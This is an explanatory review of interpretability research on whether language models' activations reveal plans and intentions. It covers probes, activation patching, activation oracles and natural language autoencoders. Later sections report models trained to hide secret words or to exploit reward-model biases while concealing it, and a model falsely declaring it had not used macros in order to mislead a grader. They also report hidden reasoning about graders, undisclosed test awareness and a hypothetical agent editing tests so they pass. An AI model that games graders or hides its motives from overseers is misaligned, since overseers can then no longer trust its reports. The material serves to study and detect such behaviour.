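In *Where's the Plan?* (May 2026), Ma and Rui asked separately whether a model's activations at the line break contain the coming rhyme and whether the model uses that information. They studied 14 models from three families: Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters), Gemma-3 (1 to 27 billion) and Llama-3 (1 to 70 billion).

A position in a poem has a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe can predict the later rhyme much better from the activations there than from those at other positions. It is a *causally active planning site* if replacing its activations with those from a poem with another rhyme substantially redirects the model towards that rhyme.

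For the first test, they trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. The rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes predicting a token eight places ahead did no better than a guess based on how common each token is. In the couplets, the larger models' activations at the line break contained a lot of information about the rhyme. In Gemma-3, the probe was more accurate at the line break than at the next token, by 11 percentage points in the smallest model and 38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the difference was clear only in the larger models.

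For the second test, Ma and Rui replaced activations, a technique called *activation patching*. They ran a line ending in "a sudden sense of fright" and a copy ending in "fear". Then they transferred the activations at one position from the "fear" run to the "fright" run. In a successful case, the model continued with "and hoped that someone would appear". These are the shares of completions that took the other rhyme when the researchers replaced all layers at one position:

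| Model | Replacing the last word of the line | Replacing the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model responded to changes at the line break. Replacing a single layer's activations there redirected up to 63% of its completions (95% confidence interval 48–78%). The rhyme depended on the last word of the line in the early layers, and on the line break from around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer between these two positions to five *attention heads*, the components that carry information between positions. Replacing only what those five heads carried from the last word to the line break redirected 57% of completions, while doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

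In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could decode the coming rhyme at the line break, but replacing the information there had almost no effect. An inspector using only the probe would have concluded that all three large models planned in the same way. The information might accumulate at the line break simply because the model attends to the word before it.

The two models may still use the line break despite these near-zero results. The original last word was still in the input, and a model that consulted both positions might have followed that word. The patching experiments also used only five pairs of lines. Jacopin reports that Hanna and Ameisen (2026) reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 models with transcoders, so the result may depend partly on the method. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma-3-27B normally reads its plan from the line break or uses the plan there only when someone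 has inserted a different one.

### What the next paragraph will be about

An agent's plan usually involves much more than one word. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for the content of a whole paragraph in the activations at the blank line before it. They count a model as planning a paragraph if the paragraph's content "is decodable from activations prior to being generated". This definition doesn't require the model to use the information.

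The researchers mainly studied Llama-3.2-3B and read its activations in two ways. In the first, they gave the model an empty prompt, inserted the activations it had produced at a paragraph break in another text, and let it continue writing. In the second, they used a linear map to convert the activations into a code that a separate program could turn into text.

To judge the results, Pochinkov and colleagues also gave the model the first few tokens of the real paragraph without any other context. They compared each reconstruction with the real text by a similarity score for which higher is better:

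| Source of the reconstruction | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Activations inserted into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations converted by the linear map | 0.55 |
| Full original context | 0.82 |

A reader could therefore learn about as much from the activations as from the paragraph's first five tokens, and most of it concerned the subject. The linear map produced a paragraph from at least a related field in 76% of cases, but it reproduced a moderate amount of detail in only 3%. Inserting the activations into an empty prompt reproduced that much detail in 15%. When the researchers tried to recover an outline of an entire document from the activations at its start, they mostly got its general subject.

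In another model, Gemma-2-9B, information about the next paragraph appeared only just before the model wrote that paragraph. The researchers had the model write about one topic and then another, and used its activations at each token to generate text. The similarity of that text to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. These activations would have given an inspector very little advance warning.

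A subject decoded from the activations may also be copied from the user's request. Pochinkov and colleagues named the topics in their prompts, and in one experiment the user asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house followed by one about monster trucks. If a decoder reads "monster trucks" from the activations at the paragraph break, the model has retrieved the next item in its instructions. This is planning under their definition, although the model need not have decided anything about the paragraph.

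The first method shows that the model can use the activations in an empty prompt. In the original text, the model also had access to the request, so Pochinkov and colleagues do not establish how much the paragraph depended on the information they decoded.

### Looking ahead and keeping several routes open

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) associates planning with two properties. A planner is *forward-looking* if its current computation serves later steps, and *branch-aware* if it keeps several possible continuations available before choosing one.

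They avoided probes because a probe can do some of the work itself. Instead, they trained a network to compress large sets of activations into a limited number of codes. They then counted how often each code for the prompt occurred together with each code for a later decision and calculated the *mutual information*:

```
I(A; B) = sum over all pairs (a, b) of  p(a, b) × log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) × p(b) ) ]
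```

This is zero if the two codes are unrelated. It would be two bits if the prompt's code always determined which of four equally common decision codes followed.

The researchers trained small models on specific tasks, one of which was to continue sentences in an artificial language where mostly local rules determine the next token. The prompt's activations shared the most information with the first decision, and only about a fifth as much with the decision at the tenth token.

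The other task was to find a path through a network of numbered points. The prompt listed the connections in random order, and the model had to write a path from point 1 to point 2, such as "1 11 8 2". On short paths like this one, the prompt's activations shared more information with the model's decision about the second intermediate point (8) than with its decision about the first (11). The model may have worked backwards from the destination, although Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note that the later point is also less uncertain. How far ahead a model's activations encode its decisions therefore seems to depend on the task.

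In the test of branch awareness, each network had two correct paths and one decoy, which shared no intermediate points. When the model wrote one correct path, the researchers measured how much information its earlier activations shared with the other correct path and with the decoy. With ordinary next-token training, the ratio of the first to the second was 7.60 for short paths and 1.45 for long ones. The models solved 92% of the short problems and 60% of the long ones.

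Bratman would call the two correct paths options until the agent settles on one. A probe that found "1 17 13 2" in the activations could therefore mislead an inspector if the model was going to write "1 11 8 2". Information about an unused path also doesn't prove that the model weighed it against the other, because any computation that works out which points connect to 1 and 2 will contain information about every correct path. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Their method describes averages over many prompts, so it can't show which paths are available in a single run.

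### The map inside a grid-world agent

The models discussed so far were writing text, but Arghal and colleagues examined one acting as an agent, the GPT-OSS-20B agent that sometimes collected useless keys. They define goal-directedness through the combination of beliefs, planning and choice of action, so they wanted to know both what the agent believed about its surroundings and where it would go.

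The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes. For each move, the agent received the whole grid as text, with one token per square, and instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the agent's performance, so it was responding to the layout and not just following a habit such as going right.

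To reconstruct the agent's map, the researchers trained a probe on activations recorded just before the model began to reason. Given the activations and the coordinates of one square, the probe classified that square as agent, goal, wall, open space or outside the grid. Repeating this for every square gave a complete map. A nonlinear probe labelled around 70% of squares correctly. On 11 by 11 grids, its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe.

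Arghal and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the model stores the map in a nonlinear form. But their linear probe had a handicap. It calculates a score for each label by adding a contribution from the activations to one from the coordinates:

```
score for "goal" = (weights × activations) + a × column + b × row + constant
```

The activations raise or lower the "goal" score by the same amount on every square. This makes it very hard for the probe to mark a particular square as the goal, no matter how the model stores that information. Training a separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

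The nonlinear probe's map was most useful for locating what the agent needed most, the goal and its own position. It found 83–99% of goal squares and 72–100% of agent squares, depending on grid size, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. Its best estimate of each position was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. It was worse at finding walls.

The agent's moves fitted the decoded map fairly well, with 82.5% of them optimal on it, averaged over the grid sizes. But about 87% were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid explained the agent's behaviour better than its supposed beliefs did. An earlier result, that 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves were right on the decoded map, needs similar caution. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61–87% were right on the real grid, depending on its size, so the probe evidently missed some of the agent's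 information about the grid.

Arghal and colleagues point out that they had forced the probe to choose one square each for the agent and the goal, although its map was blurred. When they allowed several candidate squares, the map explained more of the moves. Allowing several squares may describe an uncertain agent better, but it also makes the test easier, because each move has more ways to count as correct.

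### Decoding the moves to come

The probe that predicted the agent's next ten moves used the activations of three tokens. In one version, these were the last three tokens before the model began to reason, and in another, the last three before it gave its answer. The probe had ten outputs, one for each move, and each used the activations of all three tokens.

Arghal and colleagues avoided an *autoregressive* decoder, which would predict the moves one at a time and use each prediction to help make the next. Such a decoder could produce a coherent-looking route even if the model's activations had specified only the first move. For example, after predicting "right, right", it could add a third "right" simply because agents often keep going in the same direction.

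But predicting all ten moves at once doesn't remove every shortcut. If the activations contain only the fact that the goal is somewhere to the right, that fact alone can produce "right" for all ten outputs, giving a ten-move plan.

The decoder was 66.5% accurate on the next move with activations from after reasoning, and 41.5% accurate with those from before. Activations from after reasoning also gave better results on sequences of up to four moves, but those from before reasoning were better for sequences of five or more.

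The map also became harder to read after reasoning, with the probe's accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the wider surroundings towards the immediate choice. This fits the agent's task. Before reasoning, the model still has to work out a route, so information about the whole grid is useful. By the end, its next output is a single word such as "RIGHT". The model doesn't need the rest of the route to produce that word, and if it wrote the route down while reasoning, the route is still available in the text.

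The agent also doesn't need to remember the rest of the route, because it gets a new prompt for each move, with the updated grid but no earlier plan. So even if the model represents five moves in advance, it has to work out the second one again after making the first. The decoded sequence is a prediction of what the model will choose on five separate occasions. It isn't a stored plan by the definition used for other agents, because it doesn't last until the later decisions. The planned rhyme, by contrast, remains available until the model reaches the end of the line.

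### How impressive is 7.3%?

The decoder got five moves in a row right in 7.3% of cases, about 75 times the rate for random guessing among four directions (0.25⁵, or about 0.1%).

But most direct routes don't use all four directions. An agent heading for a goal below and to its right will mostly move down and right. Someone who knew those two directions and guessed between them would get five moves right with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%. The two guessing columns in this table are simple arithmetic, and the study itself uses only the first of them:

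| Moves in a row | Decoder before reasoning | Guessing among four directions | Guessing between the right two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 0.10% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 0.02% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 3.8% | 0.006% | 0.8% |

The decoder is only 2.3 times better than the two-direction guesser at five moves, and it's worse at predicting the first move. Its advantage grows with length, to nearly five times at seven moves. The guesser needs to know the two directions in advance, but it could get them from the activations, which contain the goal's approximate position.

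Long straight stretches could explain even more of the result. Suppose a decoder gets the first move right 41.5% of the time and predicts the same move for the next four steps. If the agent continues in the same direction 65% of the time, the decoder will get all five moves right in 0.415 × 0.65⁴, or about 7.4%, of cases. This calculation is also not from the study, and the 65% is an assumption, but it shows that a decoder could match the published result without reading any turns from the activations.

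Route length creates another difficulty. The average test route was 4.93 moves long, so many routes must have ended before the fifth move. For those, the decoder presumably had to indicate that no moves were left rather than choose among four directions. The decoder usually misjudged a route's length, although its median error was only one step.

The activations contain information about the next move, and probably about the general direction of the route. The evidence that they contain a detailed five-move plan is weaker than it first appears. Researchers could strengthen it by testing the decoder on routes that turn at least twice, or by comparing it with a decoder that receives only the direction of the goal and the most recent move.

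### Why changing one layer had no effect

To test whether the decoded information produces the agent's moves, Arghal and colleagues used pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and shared no best first move. They copied activations from one grid to the other at a single layer (the 7th, 15th or 23rd). They tried this at four places: all the tokens that describe the grid, only the changed squares, the point just before reasoning, and the point just after it. The agent's move did not change in any of the 456 runs.

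A likely reason is that the model has the same information in many places. When the researchers altered one layer's activations at the end of the prompt, the original grid was still in the input, and the model could read it again in later layers and while reasoning. Altering the grid tokens' activations at the 15th layer does not change the information that other tokens had already received from them in earlier layers. Arghal and colleagues similarly conclude that the information is spread across layers.

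Replacing all layers at once did change the move. Disruption from the procedure doesn't explain this, because the move never changed in 144 control runs where both grids called for the same move. But replacing every layer at the grid tokens is nearly the same as showing the model another grid, and replacing every layer just before the answer may transfer a decision the model has already made. Neither result shows whether the model uses a plan for later moves.

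Even a successful single-layer intervention would have left this question open, because the researchers checked only the next move. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues required the agent to complete the level by the new route. Researchers could run a similar test on GPT-OSS-20B by inserting a different five-move plan with the same first move, then checking whether the model's written reasoning follows the new plan.

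### A planned route and a standing goal

An agent with a *standing goal* pursues it across many tasks and chooses different plans in different situations. Someone whose standing goal is to save money might plan to take the bus today and cook at home tomorrow. An inspector who learned only about the plan to take the bus couldn't predict that the person would cook at home.

These studies find evidence in activations of which words a model plans to write, what an upcoming paragraph will be about and, less certainly, a few steps of a route. They don't identify standing goals. The prompt usually set the model's aim, which was to write a rhyming couplet or find the shortest way to a marked square.

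The label "goal" in Arghal and colleagues' map refers to the square marked G in the prompt. The model has to represent that square's location to reach it, just as it has to represent the locations of the walls. Every run included an instruction to go to G, so the probe can't distinguish the square marked G from the square the agent is trying to reach. Researchers could separate the two by using the same grids with an instruction to avoid G. If the probe still labelled that square "goal" in the same way, it would be detecting the marked square rather than what the agent was trying to do.

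The agent's attraction to keys looks more like a standing goal, because it persisted when keys were useless and the instructions didn't mention collecting them for their own sake. But the researchers discovered it by watching the agent move and didn't find a representation of it in the activations.

The invented coding agent could have both a planned action and a standing goal. Just before the agent edits the test, a good probe might predict from the agent's activations that it will change the expected total, giving an overseer time to stop the edit. But the activations the probe reads could be the same in an agent that thinks the old total is a typing error and in one that will make any test pass by the easiest available means. To tell these agents apart, an inspector would need to find something in the activations that also predicts what the agent does in other projects.

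## Translating activations into sentences

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Even for the Sokoban network, researchers had to guess what a plan would consist of before they could train their probes. An inspector could train a probe to predict whether the hypothetical coding agent will edit a test. But if the agent were pursuing a goal that nobody had thought of, there would be no labelled examples for training a probe to detect it.

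Researchers have trained language models to put activations into words. An *activation oracle* answers questions about activations, so the inspector needs no labelled examples. A *natural language autoencoder* describes activations without needing a question.

### Asking an oracle about another model

To build an oracle, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took a copy of the model they wanted to inspect and trained it to accept that model's activations as part of its input. They did this for four models, including Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 3.5. An inspector uses the oracle as follows:

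1. Run the target model on some text and record its activations at one layer, for one or more tokens.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, a placeholder token for each recorded activation, and a question.
3. Run the oracle on this prompt. Just after its second layer, the software adds each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Read the oracle's answer.

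Before adding a recorded activation v, the software gives it the same length as the oracle's own activation h:

```
new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖
```

If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the software rescales v to (0, 5) and adds it to h, giving (3, 9). Only the direction of v matters, so the oracle can take activations from different layers without separate adjustment.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the instructions in the target model's system prompt, such as what tone the assistant was using. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the third kind, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones.

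All these activations came from the original models, but Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on copies altered to hide information. In the *Taboo* test, 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The researchers asked the model for the secret, recorded its activations while it gave a harmless reply, and asked the oracle for the word. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. On models that secretly obeyed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

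These are large gains over other ways of reading activations, but an inspector doesn't always need activations. For example, the inspector can have the model continue a user's message that begins "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat the best method of this kind on only two of the three kinds of secret.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried the oracle on six models they had trained to give risky or harmful advice about money, sport or medicine. They ran the altered and original models on the same innocuous prompt and gave the oracle the difference between their activations. The oracle performed about as well as earlier interpretability tools and could identify, for example, that the training had involved risky finance. This shows what training changed in a model, but not that the model was considering a risky investment at the time.

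### Guesses and blind spots

Oracles have been harder to use on less well-defined problems. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the publicly released Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to disprove, and gave confident but made-up answers when pressed for details. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an account of the tests, reports that 49.4% of the answers were generic.

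An oracle may correctly describe an agent's intention without detecting that intention in the activations. Much of an oracle's training consists of predicting nearby tokens, so it can answer by recovering the nearby text and paraphrasing it, a problem known as *text inversion*. As a capable language model, it can also reason about the text it recovers. An oracle given activations from just before the invoice agent's edit might recover the words "expected total", infer that someone is cheating on a test, and report an intention to cheat that it did not find in the activations.

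*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes an attempt to fix this with better training data. The researchers used text written by the target model and avoided questions that an oracle could answer by text inversion. The new oracles were less vague and made up less, though the improvements were modest.

It might also seem sensible to train an oracle on the very model under suspicion. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can backfire. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on the activations of these copies. The table shows how often each kind of oracle recovered the hidden word from models that gave hints and whose extra training had consisted entirely of the Taboo game:

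| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Word or something close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on a model that was hiding "leaf" became worse at finding "leaf", but it could often still find "moon" in another model. A linear probe could still find the hidden word in the oracle's activations, so the oracle had kept the information but learned not to output it. Bersia and Gaintseva traced the suppression to changes in the oracle's middle and later layers. The oracle may have learned to treat the word as background because it was present in every activation during training but was almost never part of the right answer.

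The effect was smaller with models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, which were harder for every oracle. An inspector can reduce the risk by using an oracle trained on the original model. But the original may also contain a secret, which an oracle trained on it could miss in the same way.

### Describing an activation without a question

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question as well. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to restore it. In this case the compressed form is English text, and two modified copies of the target model do the work. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it, in fewer than 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries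 to produce the original activation. With h for the activation and z for the description, training minimises this loss:

```
loss = average of ‖ h − reconstructor(z) ‖²
FVE  = 1 − loss / ( average of ‖ h − mean activation ‖² )
```

FVE, the fraction of variance explained, compares the reconstructor's error with that of a program that always returns the average activation. If the program's error is 0.50 and the reconstructor's is 0.15, FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6–0.8. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with more reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

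The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore began by training both parts on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to its starting style. So when a description sounds like a report of someone's thoughts, that is at least partly because of the summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

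They also checked whether the two parts had developed a private code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Descriptions generated without a question proved useful when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and sometimes before the prompt contained any obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training data in which someone had translated foreign prompts into English but not the answers. It's hard to think of a question that would have led an inspector to that data. Asking an oracle directly about Russian might simply have produced a "yes", and when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained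 their own oracles, rewording a question could raise or lower scores by 10%.

### Editing a description

The robot model Fast-ThinkAct also came with a decoder that translated its vectors into words, but editing those words had no effect on the robot. The reconstructor can turn an edited description back into an activation, so researchers can test whether the edit changes the agent's behavior.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about the carrot. At the line break, the description of Opus 4.6's activation mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break. About half the time, the model then ended its line in "mouse" or "house",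 though some of the lines were odd. When they instead replaced the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement did work on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may just have made that word more likely. In another experiment, which avoided this problem, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

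Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its situation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) proposes a weaker reading, in which adding the vector may have the same effect as telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that some internal state affects the choice, but that state could equally be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

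### Looking for a planted goal

Nobody knows for certain what goals an ordinary model is pursuing, so researchers test their tools on models in which they have planted a goal. Marks and colleagues introduced these tests, known as auditing games, in 2025. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the model from that work, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. It was first trained on documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

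The model therefore had many odd habits that all served one purpose, pleasing reward models. To win the game, an investigator has to find that purpose, not just report a habit such as putting chocolate in recipes.

Earlier AI investigators had succeeded using a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into features much as a transcoder does. But they succeeded only when the sparse autoencoder's training data included the invented documents, so it may have served mainly to search for incriminating text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their natural language autoencoder on general text without those documents, then gave it to an investigator based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could also talk to the suspect model.

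This investigator found the purpose without access to any training data. In a typical successful run, it asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in it, and found descriptions of the model's activations that identified adding chocolate as a known bias of reward models. A new sparse autoencoder, trained on the same general text, didn't reliably help. When the investigator could search the invented documents, it usually found the Oxford study almost at once, and the descriptions added nothing. The descriptions also didn't help it find significantly more of the model's habits.

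This result is harder to interpret because the verbalizer started as a copy of the suspect model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. It may have mentioned reward models because it had learned about them, even where the activation contained no sign of them. This hardly matters for finding out which goal a model was trained to have, but it matters a lot for finding out whether the goal was active while the model was writing a recipe. The descriptions also varied by layer. Those from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

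*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which the verbalizer had not been trained on the models it described. The researchers took autoencoders built for four original models and applied them to twelve copies that had each learned to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The secret word appeared in the descriptions of 14–27% of token positions. An inspector who read only one description would probably miss the word, but one who read several dozen would have a good chance of seeing it recur.

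### What Anthropic found in its own models

Anthropic uses these tools to assess new models before release. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports experimenting with activation oracles, and the audit also used natural language autoencoders. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculating tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model told the user 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, which could look like an intention to deceive.

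The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and reused that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of the network's features confirmed that the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's.

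In one case, Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code), but it used one and added a line to its program declaring that it hadn't. Descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and described the false declaration as a way to mislead the grader. The model's visible text mentioned neither the grader nor any aim of misleading it.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that Anthropic's researchers found similar cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8. The model seemed to reason about a grader, although the prompt did not mention grading and the model's output did not acknowledge this reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing don't say how common these cases were. If an agent writes code to satisfy a grader, its good behaviour when graded is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere, and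 a monitor that reads only its reasoning text would miss the motive.

Anthropic has more systematically measured a related case, in which a model's output doesn't mention a suspicion of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of many Opus 4.6 transcripts and counted a transcript as "aware" if the description of the activations at any of those tokens referred to a test or benchmark. In ordinary coding sessions, 4% of transcripts counted as aware. The figure was above 5% for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model's output never mentioned such a suspicion. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The rate rose when the researchers altered the model's activations to make it more suspicious, and fell when they made it less so.

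Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they argue that a representation of "this prompt looks artificial" would respond to all these changes just as a belief about being tested would. The percentages also depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions revealed less awareness than the model's own words did.

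### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld mainly object to the loss itself. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the description correctly explains what the activation does.

Another researcher, whom Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention, had independently developed much the same technique, and his results illustrate the gap. In a pool of 1,000 activations from Qwen3-8B, his descriptions could be matched to the right activation 95.7% of the time. Yet linear probes did better at classifying texts from the same model's activations. When the text was an arithmetic problem such as "4 * 7 =", the descriptions mostly gave numbers like 5, 10 or 12 whatever the answer was. The activations did contain information about the answer, because a linear probe got the first digit right every time on problems of medium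 difficulty.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the same gap with a released autoencoder. The test used the autoencoder's reconstructor to turn two descriptions into activations, then checked which activation was closer to the real one. The true description came closer in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations. When the alternative was a fluent description that differed in a single false claim, the true description came closer only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The standard error was 6.7 points, so even this small advantage could be due to chance.

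A human inspector might do worse than the judge, which had access to the real activation, because a person can't interpret activations. On the other hand, Denamganaï counted the verbalizer's original text as true, although such texts often contain errors. If some of his "true" descriptions were partly false, the test was harder than it looks. The test also covered only claims about the conversation, not claims about the model's aims.

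Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their descriptions contain false claims at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat during training. They advise trusting general themes more than details. For example, a description of a passage about Korean history might correctly identify the subject but include a chronicle that isn't in the passage. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are also more often true. They use the descriptions as a source of hypotheses and test them by other means, as they did with the faulty Russian data.

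This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from claims that can be checked against the text. Nobody has shown that it also works for a claim such as "the model wants to mislead the grader". A verbalizer biased toward mentioning graders would repeat that theme at many neighbouring tokens, whether or not it was true.

### Changes to the training

Bazzani and Mossing changed the training and developed new tests that more closely resemble an auditor's work, using Qwen3-8B. One test involved information that the model seemed to have but could not report, such as the native language of an essay's writer. With nearly all the phrasings they tried, the model identified such facts more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text.

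Their improved autoencoder differs from the original in three ways:

- The verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers instead of one. The original version sometimes missed a secret word that was easier to find in earlier layers.
- It also receives a weighted summary of the activations at earlier tokens.
- In a short final phase of training, a language model rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones.

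The new version did better on most of the tests, and its claims about the text were considerably more accurate. The researchers had to introduce the reward for true claims late in training, because using it throughout made the descriptions vague and heavily hedged. The reward also made the verbalizer somewhat less likely to report a concept that the researchers had inserted into the activations.

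Results on two tests didn't improve. One asked for the age group of a blog's author, and the other came closest to a question about motives. In the second, Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, followed by one in which the square marked a wrong option. If the model got the last question wrong, the researchers reran it without the square to find out whether the square had caused the error. A judge then had to determine from the description alone whether it had. Neither the changes nor longer training made the descriptions more useful for this.

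Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a separate 2026 study in which several ways of reading activations, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. So an inspector who wants to know whether the invoice agent would have repaired the function if the repair had been easier would do better to make the repair easier and run the agent again.

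Longer training made the descriptions worse at mentioning the method behind a silent calculation, even as the reconstructions kept improving. The loss rewards whatever helps restore the activation, and the facts an auditor wants may contribute little to that.

The compute required is another obstacle, since the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This made it easier to notice when Qwen3-8B was inventing a result, because signs of the invention appeared throughout the made-up passage, but it made secret words harder to find, because the descriptions mentioned them far more often at the start of the model's reply than elsewhere.

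### What can be put into words

All these methods work only if the content an inspector wants can be expressed in words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic released in July 2026, examines which parts of a model's activity can be put into words. It draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience, which holds that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a space shared by many brain processes, and that most brain activity never enters this space.

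The researchers looked for representations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. For each layer, they measured how small changes in an activation affect the activations in the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. The average is a matrix J, which they use to score every word in the vocabulary:

```
scores = softmax( W × norm( J × h ) )
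```

Here h is the activation, W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activation into scores for words, and norm is a rescaling step. This method is called the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. The part of the activations that the lens can express in a few words is called the *J-space*. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", though neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

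The lens is built to find only content that the model is disposed to put into words. More surprisingly, the model also uses this content to think. When the J-space was suppressed, a model could still write fluently, understand its input and draw many inferences automatically, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning that it didn't write down. This suggests that an intention that a model works out silently, step by step, will often pass through representations that a tool can translate. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In one trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

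The J-lens can only show single tokens, and few goals fit into one. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends it to phrases. The paper's Concept Lens uses the top-ranked tokens and the prompt to propose candidate phrases, so "black" may lead to "black hole", and then scores each candidate against the activation. Across five models, the right phrase was among the top ten for 36.6% of test sentences when the method started from the J-lens, and for 54.5% when it started from another lens. A method that relies on a prepared list of phrases reached 21.7%. In one example, a model answered a question about the youngest of several people using statements that contradicted each other. Its answer didn't mention the problem, but the lens showed "contradiction between the statements".

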